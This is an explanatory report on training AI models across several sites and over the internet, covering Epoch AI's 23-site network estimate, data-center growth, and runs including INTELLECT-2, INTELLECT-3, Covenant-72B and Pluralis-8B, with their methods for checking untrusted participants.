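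The batch size estimate matters most. Epoch AI extrapolates its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from research suggesting that the critical batch size, beyond which more text per batch hardly helps, grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million tokens per batch. If batches larger than this did not help, the run would need about 32 million updates, each with only 0.27 seconds of computation, and a 0.22-second exchange per update would lengthen the run by up to 80%. The square-root rule makes this unlikely, but nobody has trained with a batch of a billion tokens.

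The plan depends much less on the delay estimate. If real cables doubled the signal delay, as in NVIDIA's test, the exchange would take about 240 milliseconds, still within the limit.

Epoch AI estimates the network's cost at $410 million, most of it for cable. Burying the cable costs about $53,000 per kilometer and its 120 pairs of fiber cost another $6,700 per kilometer, or about $290 million in total over 4,800 km. Switches for the 23 sites make up the remaining $120 million. The buildings would cost $90 billion and the servers $150 billion.

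Epoch AI's network estimate leaves out the transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light at each end of a fiber. A 6 Pbit/s link needs 7,500 channels of 800 Gbit/s, each with a transceiver at both ends, so 23 links need about 345,000 transceivers. At an illustrative price of $10,000 each, they would cost about $3.5 billion, more than eight times the estimate for the whole network. That would still be under 4% of the cost of the buildings, so the conclusion that the network is affordable still holds.

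Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer single campuses for as long as they can get the power. Using several sites adds points of failure, and laying cables and constructing buildings in many states requires many permits. A single campus can also use any training method that works between distant sites, as well as future methods that might need too much communication to work between them.

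The reasons to spread training over several sites come mostly from the electricity system. Utilities are reluctant to build for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt, and requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centers if the centers reduced their consumption for 22 hours a year.

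### Single sites have kept growing

Since Epoch AI made this argument, single campuses have grown quickly. Its researchers found in September 2026 that the record power capacity of a single data center had doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to a summary in Epoch AI's collection. Measured in computing capacity, the record doubled every seven months, presumably because newer chips do more work per watt. The following records come from the table that Epoch AI published in June:

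| Date | Largest site | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |

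A single site of this kind can hold a very large run. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Fairwater Atlanta could complete about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that the original run took.

By November 2026, Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, was the largest site, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That exceeds the limit of about a gigawatt that Epoch AI had expected for single sites, and the five largest planned sites will have between 1.5 and 2.3 gigawatts. These estimates are rough, with about 80% of them within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI warns that a site may be running many jobs for several users, so its power limits the size of a run there but doesn't show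 what the owner actually trained.

The 10 gigawatts in the 23-site plan include cooling and other overheads, and the computing equipment alone would take about 7.7. If the record kept doubling every ten months, one site would reach that level in the spring of 2029. Announced projects fall short of this trend, which points to about 3.6 gigawatts by the second quarter of 2028. The largest project Epoch AI tracks for that date, Fairwater Wisconsin, would have about 2.3. Companies may still announce larger sites, since new ones take less than two years to build. Otherwise, a developer that wants to stay on the trend will have to combine campuses.

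### Campuses abroad

The June 2026 table lists several campuses outside the United States and China, which a large developer could combine with sites in other countries to train across borders. Sizes for the four below are in H100 equivalents, and anything dated after early June 2026 is an Epoch AI forecast.

| Site | Country | Listed user | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | OpenAI | 250,000 in December 2026; 2 million in January 2028 |
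| Sines | Portugal | Microsoft | 32,000 in April 2026; 470,000 in September 2027 |
| Nusajaya | Malaysia | none | 280,000 in January 2026 |
| Batam | Indonesia | none | 84,000 in April 2026 |

Epoch AI's table lists who uses each site, but not whether they use it to train models or to answer users' questions. According to the table, Stargate UAE, which belongs to the Emirati company G42, had no working capacity before December 2026, so it cannot have contributed to the models that OpenAI released earlier that year. Sines had about 4% of the capacity of Meta's largest site, so it would play a minor part in any frontier run. OpenAI has also announced sites in the United Kingdom, starting at Cobalt Park near Newcastle. The training sites that OpenAI named in May 2026, Abilene and Fairwater, are both in the United States, but it presented them as examples, not as a full list.

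This could change quickly. Stargate UAE is forecast to have about twice the capacity in January 2028 that Epoch AI expected Abilene to have in November 2026. Abu Dhabi and Texas are roughly 13,000 km apart, so a signal would take at least 65 milliseconds each way. That delay would be tolerable in a run where each update takes several seconds, but the two sites would have to share undersea cables that carry far less than the links in Epoch AI's plan. OpenAI could avoid the cables by training a whole model at a single site in the Emirates, which would leave no traffic between countries for an inspector to notice.

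## INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3, and the move to reinforcement learning in 2025

After INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect moved from pre-training to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the scores its answers receive. Its next model, INTELLECT-2 (May 2025), had 32 billion parameters, and anyone with suitable machines could help train it without prior approval. The company made it by post-training, or further training, QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team.

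### Writing answers and learning from them

In each round of reinforcement learning, some machines run the model to write answers, called rollouts, to a set of problems. Other machines then update the model's weights according to how good those answers were.

INTELLECT-2 used GRPO, a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem. In INTELLECT-2, a program scored each answer 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. In the simplest version of GRPO, an answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of its group. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

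Updating the weights takes fast links because, as in pre-training, the chips have to combine the gradients they compute. Machines that write answers don't need fast links, since each one receives a copy of the weights and some problems, sends back text, and exchanges nothing with the others. They can therefore be slow, unreliable or on different continents.

The technical report *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes rounds of 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 problems. Even if every answer had 10,000 tokens of about four bytes each, the text of a whole round would be about 160 MB. The weights took up 62 GB, so nearly all the traffic went from the training machines to the machines that generated the answers.

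Generating text also needs less memory than training, since the machine stores no gradients or optimizer statistics. According to *INTELLECT-2*, Prime Intellect's launch announcement of April 2025, a computer with four RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards was enough to take part.

Kryś and colleagues add that forward passes can outnumber backward passes by 1,000 to 1 in this kind of training, because the model runs a forward pass for each new token it writes. That ratio exaggerates the forward passes' share of the computation, since each one handles a single token, while one backward pass handles the whole answer. By the rule of thumb that a forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token and a backward pass takes four, writing a token takes a third of the operations needed to learn from it. Writing still occupies the chips for longer, as Epoch AI points out, because the speed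 of their memory limits how fast they can write.

### Working with old weights

In basic reinforcement learning, the machines that write answers wait for the latest weights, and the machines that train the model then wait for the answers. Prime Intellect used an asynchronous version, in which the first group keeps writing with an older copy of the model while the second prepares a newer one. INTELLECT-2 learned from answers written with weights two rounds old. An answer from a slightly outdated model is still a real attempt at the problem, and its score is still useful for training.

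Before the run, Jaghouar and colleagues tested how much delay training can tolerate by repeating an existing math training run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with delays of up to four steps. Rewards rose as they had without delay. The model was about a twentieth the size of INTELLECT-2 and its answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, so the test is only indirect evidence for the larger run.

A two-round delay gives the system a time budget. New weights have to reach the writers, and enough checked answers have to come back, before the training machines finish two more rounds. Jaghouar and colleagues give the times for two experiments, one with short answers and a main run with longer ones:

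| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Length requested from the model | 1,000 to 4,000 tokens | 2,000 to 10,000 tokens |
| Sending out new weights | 14 min | 14 min |
| Collecting enough checked answers | 22 min | 29 min |
| Total delay | 36 min | 43 min |
| Time to train for two rounds | 44 min | 42 min |

The new batch arrived about eight minutes before the training machines needed it when answers were short, and about when they needed it when answers were long, which fits the claim of "nearly perfect computational overlap". This timing depends on the swarm working on several batches at once. If it had to finish each 29-minute batch before starting the next, the training machines would have waited eight minutes in every 29, because they took 21 minutes per round.

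### Sending out the weights

Prime Intellect distributed the weights with its SHARDCAST software, which resembles the networks that deliver online video. An origin server cuts the weights file into pieces, called shards. Relay servers download the shards and pass them on immediately, so a machine generating answers can start downloading before any relay has the complete file.

If every writer chose the fastest relay, that relay would slow down under the load. Each writer therefore first requests a dummy file from every relay and estimates

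expected throughput = success rate × bandwidth

It then picks relays at random, with probabilities proportional to these estimates, and keeps updating the estimates. With two relays at 600 and 300 Mbit/s that both work reliably, two thirds of the requests go to the faster one. The relays kept only the last five versions of the weights, partly to save disk space and partly because the trainers usually rejected answers from older versions.

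The 14 minutes in the table correspond to about 590 Mbit/s. Writers with better connections got the weights and started sooner. Each writer computed a checksum of the assembled file and compared it with one from the training machines. If the two differed, the writer waited for the next version, since a second download would probably have arrived too late to be useful.

Jaghouar and colleagues decided against letting writers pass shards directly to each other, which would have reduced the load on the relays, because participants would have seen each other's internet addresses and could have attacked each other's machines. The team kept control of the relays, which accepted traffic only from writers known to be active.

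### Checking answers from strangers

Anyone could join, so a participant might run a smaller model and submit its answers as if they came from the required one. Prime Intellect's main defense was TOPLOC, a method for verifying that a particular model processed a particular text.

As the model writes an answer, the participant's software condenses its final activations, the numbers in the last layer, into a short fingerprint every 32 tokens. A validator, a machine that Prime Intellect trusts, later runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. Checking can be up to 100 times faster than writing, because reading an existing text takes one pass through the model instead of one pass per token. The fingerprints still match despite small rounding differences between types of GPU, but not if someone uses another model or a compressed version. Making the fingerprints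 slowed the writing by only about 1%.

TOPLOC alone leaves some ways to cheat, and the validators had a separate check for each:

- A participant could write the text with a small model and then run the large one over it to produce valid fingerprints. The large model would consider many of the small model's words unlikely, and the validators looked for that pattern.
- Ending answers early would save work. An answer had to reach the maximum length or end with the model's stop token, to which the model had to give a probability above 10%.
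- A participant could select easy problems. The software therefore chose them by a formula based on the participant's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions, and the validators could repeat the calculation.

The validators checked only a random sample of the answers, and a check usually took less than a minute. Participants did not know which answers the validators would check, so cheating on any of them was risky. When a file failed the check, the system penalized the participant and removed their machine from the pool.

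Participation was open, but Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the system were still centralized. Prime Intellect ran the service that listed participating machines and the one that gave them tasks, and a failure of either could have stopped the whole run.

### Where INTELLECT-2 learned

The word "permissionless" applies to the contributors whose machines generated the answers used in training. Only what Jaghouar and colleagues call "a trusted training cluster" updated the weights. They do not say where it was, who owned it or how many chips it had. Prime Intellect's plans for future work also suggest that it was a single cluster. The company's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) proposed using DiLoCo to combine models that learn separately, which would have spread the weight updates over several clusters for the first time in its reinforcement learning.

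"Globally distributed" therefore means something different for INTELLECT-2 than for INTELLECT-1. In INTELLECT-1, nodes on three continents all computed updates to the weights, while in INTELLECT-2 the dispersed machines generated rollouts and a single cluster trained on them. INTELLECT-2 is still a multi-site run if rollouts count as part of the training computation, and a compute limit would have to specify whether they do.

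Jaghouar and colleagues report that the machines writing answers used 4.5 times as many FLOP as the training cluster, and elsewhere they round this to four times. On either figure, about 80% of the compute was outside the cluster. One reason is that the trainers discarded any group of answers with identical scores, since such a group has no advantages to learn from, and the machines kept writing answers until the batch was full.

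The report does not explain how the FLOP were counted. By the rule of thumb above, the chips generating text would have had to produce at least 13 tokens for every token the cluster learned from. The discarded groups could account for some of this, but the ratio may instead compare the peak computing capacity of the two sets of chips.

The number of participants is also uncertain. Epoch AI says that INTELLECT-2 coordinated more than 800 nodes, which would make it the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run as of the end of 2025. The technical report's acknowledgements list 18 contributors by name or screen name, one of which matches co-author Jack Min Ong. The list begins with "This includes", so it may be incomplete. The two numbers are compatible because one contributor can run many nodes.

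Jaghouar and colleagues do not list the countries where the writer machines were located either. Each machine sent its internet address and hardware details to Prime Intellect when it registered, so the company could have estimated most locations, but it has not published an estimate.

### A small gain, and a doubt about it

Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-2 with QwQ-32B, the model it started from, and with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. All scores are percentages.

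| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 | 78.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 | 65.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 | 64.1 |
| GPQA | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 | 71.6 |
| IFEval | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 | 82.7 |

The gains over QwQ-32B are small. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a gain of 2.2 percentage points is less than one problem. INTELLECT-2 was also instructed to think for 10,000 tokens, and the other models were not, so the comparison is not quite equal. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the drop on IFEval to training only on mathematics and programming.

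Kryś and colleagues cite a later benchmarking study by Hochlehnert and colleagues in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. They consider it unclear whether decentralized training or more general weaknesses in reinforcement learning methods caused this.

Other features of the run could explain a poor result. QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. Jaghouar and colleagues found it less stable to train than another model with the same pre-training, and suspected that the earlier reinforcement learning was the cause. In preliminary tests, models collapsed after apparently normal progress, so the team strictly limited the size of each update. All the experiments took place within two weeks. A second run from QwQ-32B at one site, with the same settings and no delay, could have separated these causes from the effect of dispersed writers,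 but Prime Intellect did not report one.

The run also failed at one of its own aims, which was to let users choose how long the model thinks. Each problem came with a requested length, and the reward was

total reward = score − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

A correct answer of 6,000 tokens to a request for 4,000 would earn 1 − 0.0003 × 2,000 = 0.4. The penalties shrank during training, but too slowly for the model to learn to keep to the requested length. Prime Intellect had also planned to request short answers from slow machines and long ones from fast machines, so that all would finish at about the same time.

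### INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster

Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-3 on November 26, 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of which are used for each token. Prime Intellect trained it from GLM-4.5-Air, an open base model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-3* that all the training, including preliminary experiments, took place over two months on one cluster of 512 H200 chips, a version of NVIDIA's H100 with more memory. The cluster had 64 nodes, connected by a 400 Gbit/s network of a type common inside data centers. Epoch AI therefore calls the setting "centralized".

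The engineers first trained the model on example answers. For the reinforcement learning they used 60 nodes, of which 44 wrote answers and 16 updated the weights. They divided the work as in INTELLECT-2, but with every machine in one cluster. Each round again had 4,096 answers and took about 25 minutes.

When new weights arrived in the middle of an answer, the writers paused, loaded them and continued the same text, so several versions of the model could contribute to one answer. The trainers discarded any answer that involved more than eight versions. Without this method, a round took more than twice as long.

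Neither the technical report nor the release announcement, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3*, explains why the company used one cluster, but one advantage is faster transfer of the model's weights. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 212 GB. Sending them at the 590 Mbit/s that SHARDCAST achieved would take 48 minutes, or nearly two training rounds, so the machines generating responses would have received only every second version. Sending them over a single 400 Gbit/s connection takes about four seconds.

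Dispersed writers may still have been possible. The training software was designed for a delay of several steps, and Senghaas and colleagues say its writing service could operate across several clusters. The announcement recommends asynchronous training for a reason unrelated to distance. If all machines have to wait for the slowest answer, long tasks waste a lot of computing time.

Some dispersed computation contributed to INTELLECT-3 indirectly. Its programming tasks draw heavily on SYNTHETIC-2, a dataset of problems and answers that Prime Intellect generated on scattered machines earlier in 2025, before the training began.

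INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0% on AIME 2025 and 69.3% on LiveCodeBench, against 82.0% and 61.5% for Z.ai's finished version of GLM-4.5-Air. INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 also differed in their starting models, data and training time, so INTELLECT-3's larger gain is not evidence that the distance between its machines held INTELLECT-2 back.

### Prime Intellect in 2026

Senghaas and colleagues wrote that they would keep training INTELLECT-3 on longer tasks in which the model uses tools. As of early June 2026, no post title on Prime Intellect's blog mentioned INTELLECT-4 or a new run across several sites. Most titles were about customer products, reinforcement learning research and partnerships. Titles may not mention where the chips are, so this is only weak evidence that the company did all its training at single sites.

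Prime Intellect's main product is Lab, which it introduced in February and released in May. Sacra's company profile, *Prime Intellect*, describes Lab as a managed version of the company's own training system. In June the company published a post on using Lab to post-train NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models and joined NVIDIA's coalition for developing open models.

Prime Intellect still presents itself as a model developer. In a text on the website of its investor Intel Capital, the company says it trains "open frontier models" and sells customers the tools it uses to do so. It also still runs a marketplace where customers can rent GPUs from many providers in several places. It is not publicly known whether any customer has used Lab to train one model across sites.

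## Open-participation runs over the internet, 2025 and 2026

While Prime Intellect moved to reinforcement learning, three other developers kept pre-training models over the internet. Nous Research admitted only approved participants to its largest run. Covenant AI and Pluralis Research opened their runs to anyone with suitable hardware, so they had to handle machines joining and leaving during training and participants who might cheat.

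### Nous Research and Consilience 40B

Nous Research trained its models with DisTrO, a family of optimizers developed from DeMo. According to Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, the first public DisTrO test, in 2024, trained a language model with 15 billion parameters, 50% more than INTELLECT-1. The number of tokens and the locations of the machines are unconfirmed.

That test used the code of Psyche, the network on which Nous based its later runs. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a coordinator that holds the authoritative state of each run. The coordinator is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a shared record that many computers keep in agreement). The training machines communicate directly with each other. As in DeMo, they select a few coefficients from each block of the update, but Nous found that they could send only the signs and positions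 of these coefficients. If a machine selects 0.8 and −0.5, it sends +1 and −1 with their positions. This reduced the updates to less than a third of their previous size.

The first run on Psyche's test network trained Consilience 40B, a model with 40 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) lists the run at 1.2 trillion tokens of web text and code from FineWeb, FineWeb-2 and The Stack v2. FineWeb alone contains 15 trillion tokens, according to *Agora*, the technical report on Pluralis-8B (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), so a single pass over all three collections would have taken more than 12 times as long.

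Consilience stopped well short of its planned length, unless Nous planned to use only a small sample of its data. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls it the "initial training run" and announces a move "from provability to performance", with several new models training at once. The 40-billion-parameter checkpoint was last updated on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2025. The site also lists newer models with 4 billion parameters, whose names suggest tests of different data mixtures. Lidin and colleagues still described Consilience as ongoing in 2026, but that was probably out of date.

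When Lidin and colleagues tested the unfinished Consilience model without example questions, it scored 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. INTELLECT-1, with a quarter of the parameters, scored 32.7% and did better on all seven tests. These results reveal little about training over the internet, because Consilience had been trained on only 30 tokens per parameter, compared with 100 for INTELLECT-1, and may never have reached the final phase in which developers lower the learning rate.

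Nous later trained Hermes 4.3 both conventionally and on Psyche to check whether DisTrO was ready for production. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the Psyche run was stable and averaged 144,000 tokens per second on 24 nodes.

Nous ran Consilience much as Prime Intellect ran INTELLECT-1, although the coordinator was on a public blockchain. Nous approved the participants, chose the model and the data, and decided when to move on. There is no confirmed list of the countries where the machines were.

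### A 107-billion-parameter test on a simulated network

In June 2025, Jack Clark reported in *Import AI 418* on DiLoCoX, a distributed training run that he attributed to researchers at China Mobile and the start-up Zero Gravity Labs. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 107-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 on 160 GPUs in 20 servers, with software slowing the data-parallel traffic between the machines to 1 Gbit/s. The test therefore shows what such a link would allow, but it does not document a run in several places.

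DiLoCoX adds pipeline parallelism to DiLoCo. The copies of the model exchange their updates while they train for the next round, and compression and infrequent exchanges together cut the traffic about a thousandfold. Training ran at 3,728 tokens per second, 357 times as fast as plain data parallelism on the same slow link. At that speed, training on 1 trillion tokens would take eight and a half years.

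Qi and colleagues stopped after 4,000 steps, when the loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for data parallelism. This gap makes perplexity 35% higher, though they call it negligible. More than half of the gap came from the adaptive compression. Without it, the loss was 4.02, but training ran at less than a third of the speed. In the largest Streaming DiLoCo comparison, the losses differed by at most 0.01. Clark warned that the model was probably far from fully trained, and that the researchers had reduced the risk of training at this scale but had not completed such a run.

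### Covenant-72B and its anonymous peers

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues presented Covenant-72B as the largest collaborative pre-training run on globally distributed machines, by both compute and model size. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant held a full copy of the model and was expected to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Participants needed no approval to join, but they had to own or rent an expensive data-center server.

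The peers used SparseLoCo, which adds strong compression to DiLoCo's schedule. One round worked as follows:

1. As in DiLoCo, the peers trained separately, in this case for 30 inner steps, which took 20 minutes.
2. Each peer added 95% of its error feedback, the unsent part of earlier updates, to the change in its weights.
3. It divided the result into blocks of 4,096 numbers, kept the 64 largest in each block and rounded them to 2 bits.
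4. It uploaded these numbers and their positions to online storage.
5. A validator selected up to 20 uploads. Every peer downloaded them and applied their average to the shared weights.

A position among 4,096 takes 12 bits, so each number costs 14 bits in total. Compared with sending the whole block in 32 bits, this saves a factor of

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) = 146

and, with 30 steps between exchanges, each peer uploads about 4,400 times less than in ordinary data parallelism. The saving on downloads is smaller, because each peer has to fetch the updates of up to 19 others.

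Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round on average, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time training. They also report that each peer's connection was limited to 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. These figures are inconsistent. One compressed update of 72 billion weights is nearly 16 Gbit, which takes 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mbit/s. Downloading 19 of them at 500 Mbit/s takes another ten minutes, so the chips would spend only about 62% of their time training. The 70 seconds would be roughly right if the limits were in megabytes per second. In that case the peers had connections of up to 4 Gbit/s, much faster than ordinary home internet.

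An average of 16.9 peers contributed to each round. If rounds lasted 20 minutes throughout, the main phase took about 5,500 rounds, or roughly 80 days.

### Paying and filtering strangers

INTELLECT-2 used answers from strangers, which had to be checked. Covenant AI accepted updates to the model itself, which could do more damage than bad answers. Its scoring system, Gauntlet, rewards peers for useful updates and selects whose updates are averaged. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain whose participants supply computing power for AI tasks.

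In the main test, the validator measures the model's loss on a small amount of text, applies one peer's update and measures the loss again. A useful update lowers the loss. Testing every update this way would take too long, so the validator tests some of the peers in each round and keeps a running ranking. It also runs quick checks on every peer, such as whether the peer's copy still matches the shared model.

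A peer could copy someone else's update, which would also lower the loss. Gauntlet therefore assigns each peer its own data and tests the update on both that data and other text. An honest update should lower the loss more on the assigned data. If an update lowers it by 0.004 on the assigned data and by 0.006 on the other text, for example, the peer has probably not trained on its own data and gets a negative score. Gauntlet also rescales updates by their typical size, so one peer cannot dominate the average by sending very large numbers.

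On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, about 44% more than the number whose updates counted. Covenant AI aimed for a small surplus so that a replacement was ready whenever a peer dropped out. At least 70 different peers contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues counted blockchain identification numbers, which can change owners, so the true number may be higher.

Contributions to Covenant-72B's training were recorded publicly, but the identification numbers do not show where the servers were, so the training locations are unknown.

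Covenant AI kept control of the model's design and training data, and it prepared the text in advance. When participation fell, it held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps, and when progress stalled late in the run, it reduced the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65. The later training on example conversations took place offline. The validator had the most direct power over participants, since an update it did not select had no effect on the model. All the peers relied on storage from one company, Cloudflare, to exchange updates.

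### Covenant-72B against models from one cluster

The table shows percentage scores on four of the seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. INTELLECT-1 scores lower here than in Prime Intellect's own table, presumably because these tests included no worked examples.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Trained | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | MMLU |
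|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | over the internet | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | centrally | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | centrally | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 | 65.6 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | over the internet | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 | 32.7 |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | over the internet | 31.1 | 63.7 | 57.0 | 24.2 |

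Covenant-72B is clearly better than the earlier internet models and close to the two centrally trained ones. It scored slightly higher than LLaMA-2-70B on exam questions after training on little more than half as many tokens, but lower on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B is still far behind the best models of 2026.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled. The models were trained on different data, and Covenant AI finished with 14.2 billion tokens of selected material, about 27% of it instruction data. This final stage raised scores on some of the harder tests and slightly lowered them on some of the easier ones. Better data could therefore hide a drop in quality caused by SparseLoCo. However, Lidin and colleagues report that SparseLoCo also did better than ordinary training on some of these tests in small experiments with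 identical data.

### Pluralis-8B, a model in seven pieces

Each peer training Covenant-72B had to hold the whole model. Pluralis Research instead used pipeline parallelism so that people with a single consumer graphics card could take part. Epoch AI mentions an earlier 7.5-billion-parameter model that Pluralis trained through a volunteer network. Pluralis's next model, Pluralis-8B, has 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of educational web text between May 14 and June 23, 2026.

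The software, called Agora, divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages. The first and last stages had six layers each, and the five in the middle had four each. Each worker was one GPU that held a copy of one stage, and several workers held the same stage. Separate programs called trainers, which needed no GPU, took text from the dataset and sent it through the stages.

A trainer sent a passage of 4,096 tokens to a worker in the first stage, received the activations, and sent them to a worker in the second stage. This continued until the last stage calculated the error, and the trainer then passed the gradients back through the same workers. It gave priority to workers that had recently been fast and skipped any that failed to respond. Workers stored nothing between the two passes, which made them easy to replace but meant that each had to repeat its forward pass before the backward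 one. The repetition added about a third to the computation, by the rule of thumb that a backward pass takes twice as many operations as a forward pass.

Each passage made 14 round trips between the trainer and the stages, which added about 0.4 seconds at the contributors' median delay of 28 milliseconds. Agora kept workers busy during this wait by running about 745 trainers at once, so that workers usually had another passage in the queue.

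The size of the activations was a harder problem. Each stage sent the next 5,120 numbers per token, so one passage came to 671 Mbit and would have taken more than three seconds on a 200 Mbit/s line. Pluralis reduced this a hundredfold by requiring every layer's output to be a combination of the same 51 or so fixed patterns, each 5,120 numbers long, so that workers sent only the amount of each pattern.

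This compression loses no information. For example, if the only allowed pattern is (0.6, 0.8) and a layer produces (3, 4), which is 5 times the pattern, the worker sends the number 5 and the receiver multiplies the pattern by 5 to recover (3, 4). But the model is more restricted. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, whereas the same design without the restriction would have about 12 billion.

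### Averaging 5% of the weights

Workers with copies of the same stage made their own updates, so their weights diverged. Every 20 steps, they averaged 5% of their weights, using a different 5% each time, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps. Pluralis calls this method AsyncSPARTA. Training continued during the exchange, which could take several steps.

A worker could not simply overwrite its weights with the average, because that would erase what it had learned in the meantime. Suppose that a weight was 1.00 when the exchange began, the average came back as 0.96, and the worker had since moved its own copy to 1.02. Agora applied only the difference:

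1.02 + (0.96 − 1.00) = 0.98

The drift between copies also explains why the gradients had to return through the same workers. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, Avraham and colleagues let the gradients return through any worker in the stage, and the loss was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps.

A new contributor usually started with an outdated copy of its stage. For 400 steps it only received averages, and for another 100 it processed text without influencing the other copies. At about 50 seconds per step, these 500 steps took roughly seven hours.

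### 330 machines over 40 days

The 176 operators contributed 330 nodes, though Pluralis allowed only about 60 at a time. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the average stay was about three days. Computers at 612 internet addresses asked to join, and 208 of them got in at least once, after a median wait of 5.8 hours.

Of the contributed nodes, 55% used consumer graphics cards such as the RTX 4090 and 5090. But 22% used the L40S, a data-center card, and the median machine had 504 GB of memory, far more than a home computer has. Many contributors therefore probably rented servers or used workplace machines. Each node needed at least 24 GB of graphics memory and a download speed of 200 Mbit/s.

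The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. To compare this with a conventional cluster, Avraham and colleagues divided the speed by the combined theoretical capacity of the GPUs, in trillions of operations per second. During a stable part of the run, this gave

171,500 / 39,749 = 4.3 tokens

per trillion operations. The usual figure was 4.2, or 63% of what a cluster of H100s achieved when training Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Much of the loss was in the middle stages, whose GPUs were busy only 42 to 50% of the time. Pluralis had deliberately given these stages spare capacity so that departures would not slow the run.

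Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once. The training loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. In tests with the smaller model, training slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the expected workers completed each averaging round, and it recovered after the failing machines had gone. This suggests roughly how many dropouts a run can tolerate.

Pluralis-8B finished with a training loss of 2.41. A comparison run in a central cluster had a slightly lower loss but covered only the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. It used the same restricted design and sparse averaging, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines and connections but not of the compression. Avraham and colleagues wanted to show that the system works, not to build a leading model, and they compare training losses instead of benchmark scores.

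### What Pluralis kept in its own hands

Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". A single admission service, the Authorizer, checked each machine's hardware, connection and software, assigned it to a stage and issued a temporary credential. Pluralis could expel a participant by refusing to renew the credential. The company also ran the monitoring services and stored the checkpoints.

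Pluralis's own machines did a large share of the training. They trained the model alone for the first 5,000 steps. After that, Pluralis kept the first and last stages to itself, using 8 nodes for the first and 16 for the last, and ran four nodes in each middle stage. Only its machines calculated the averages, so that a contributor who left could not disrupt a round.

The first and last stages accounted for 30% of the network's theoretical capacity during the stable period. Each node in those stages had a capacity of about 504 trillion operations per second. If the 20 Pluralis nodes in the middle stages were of the same type, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the network's capacity and outside contributors supplied about 44%.

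An ordinary contributor to Agora saw only one stage, but Pluralis had machines in all seven and saved their weights every 500 steps. Pluralis must therefore have held the complete weights, although it presents Agora as a system in which no single party ever does.

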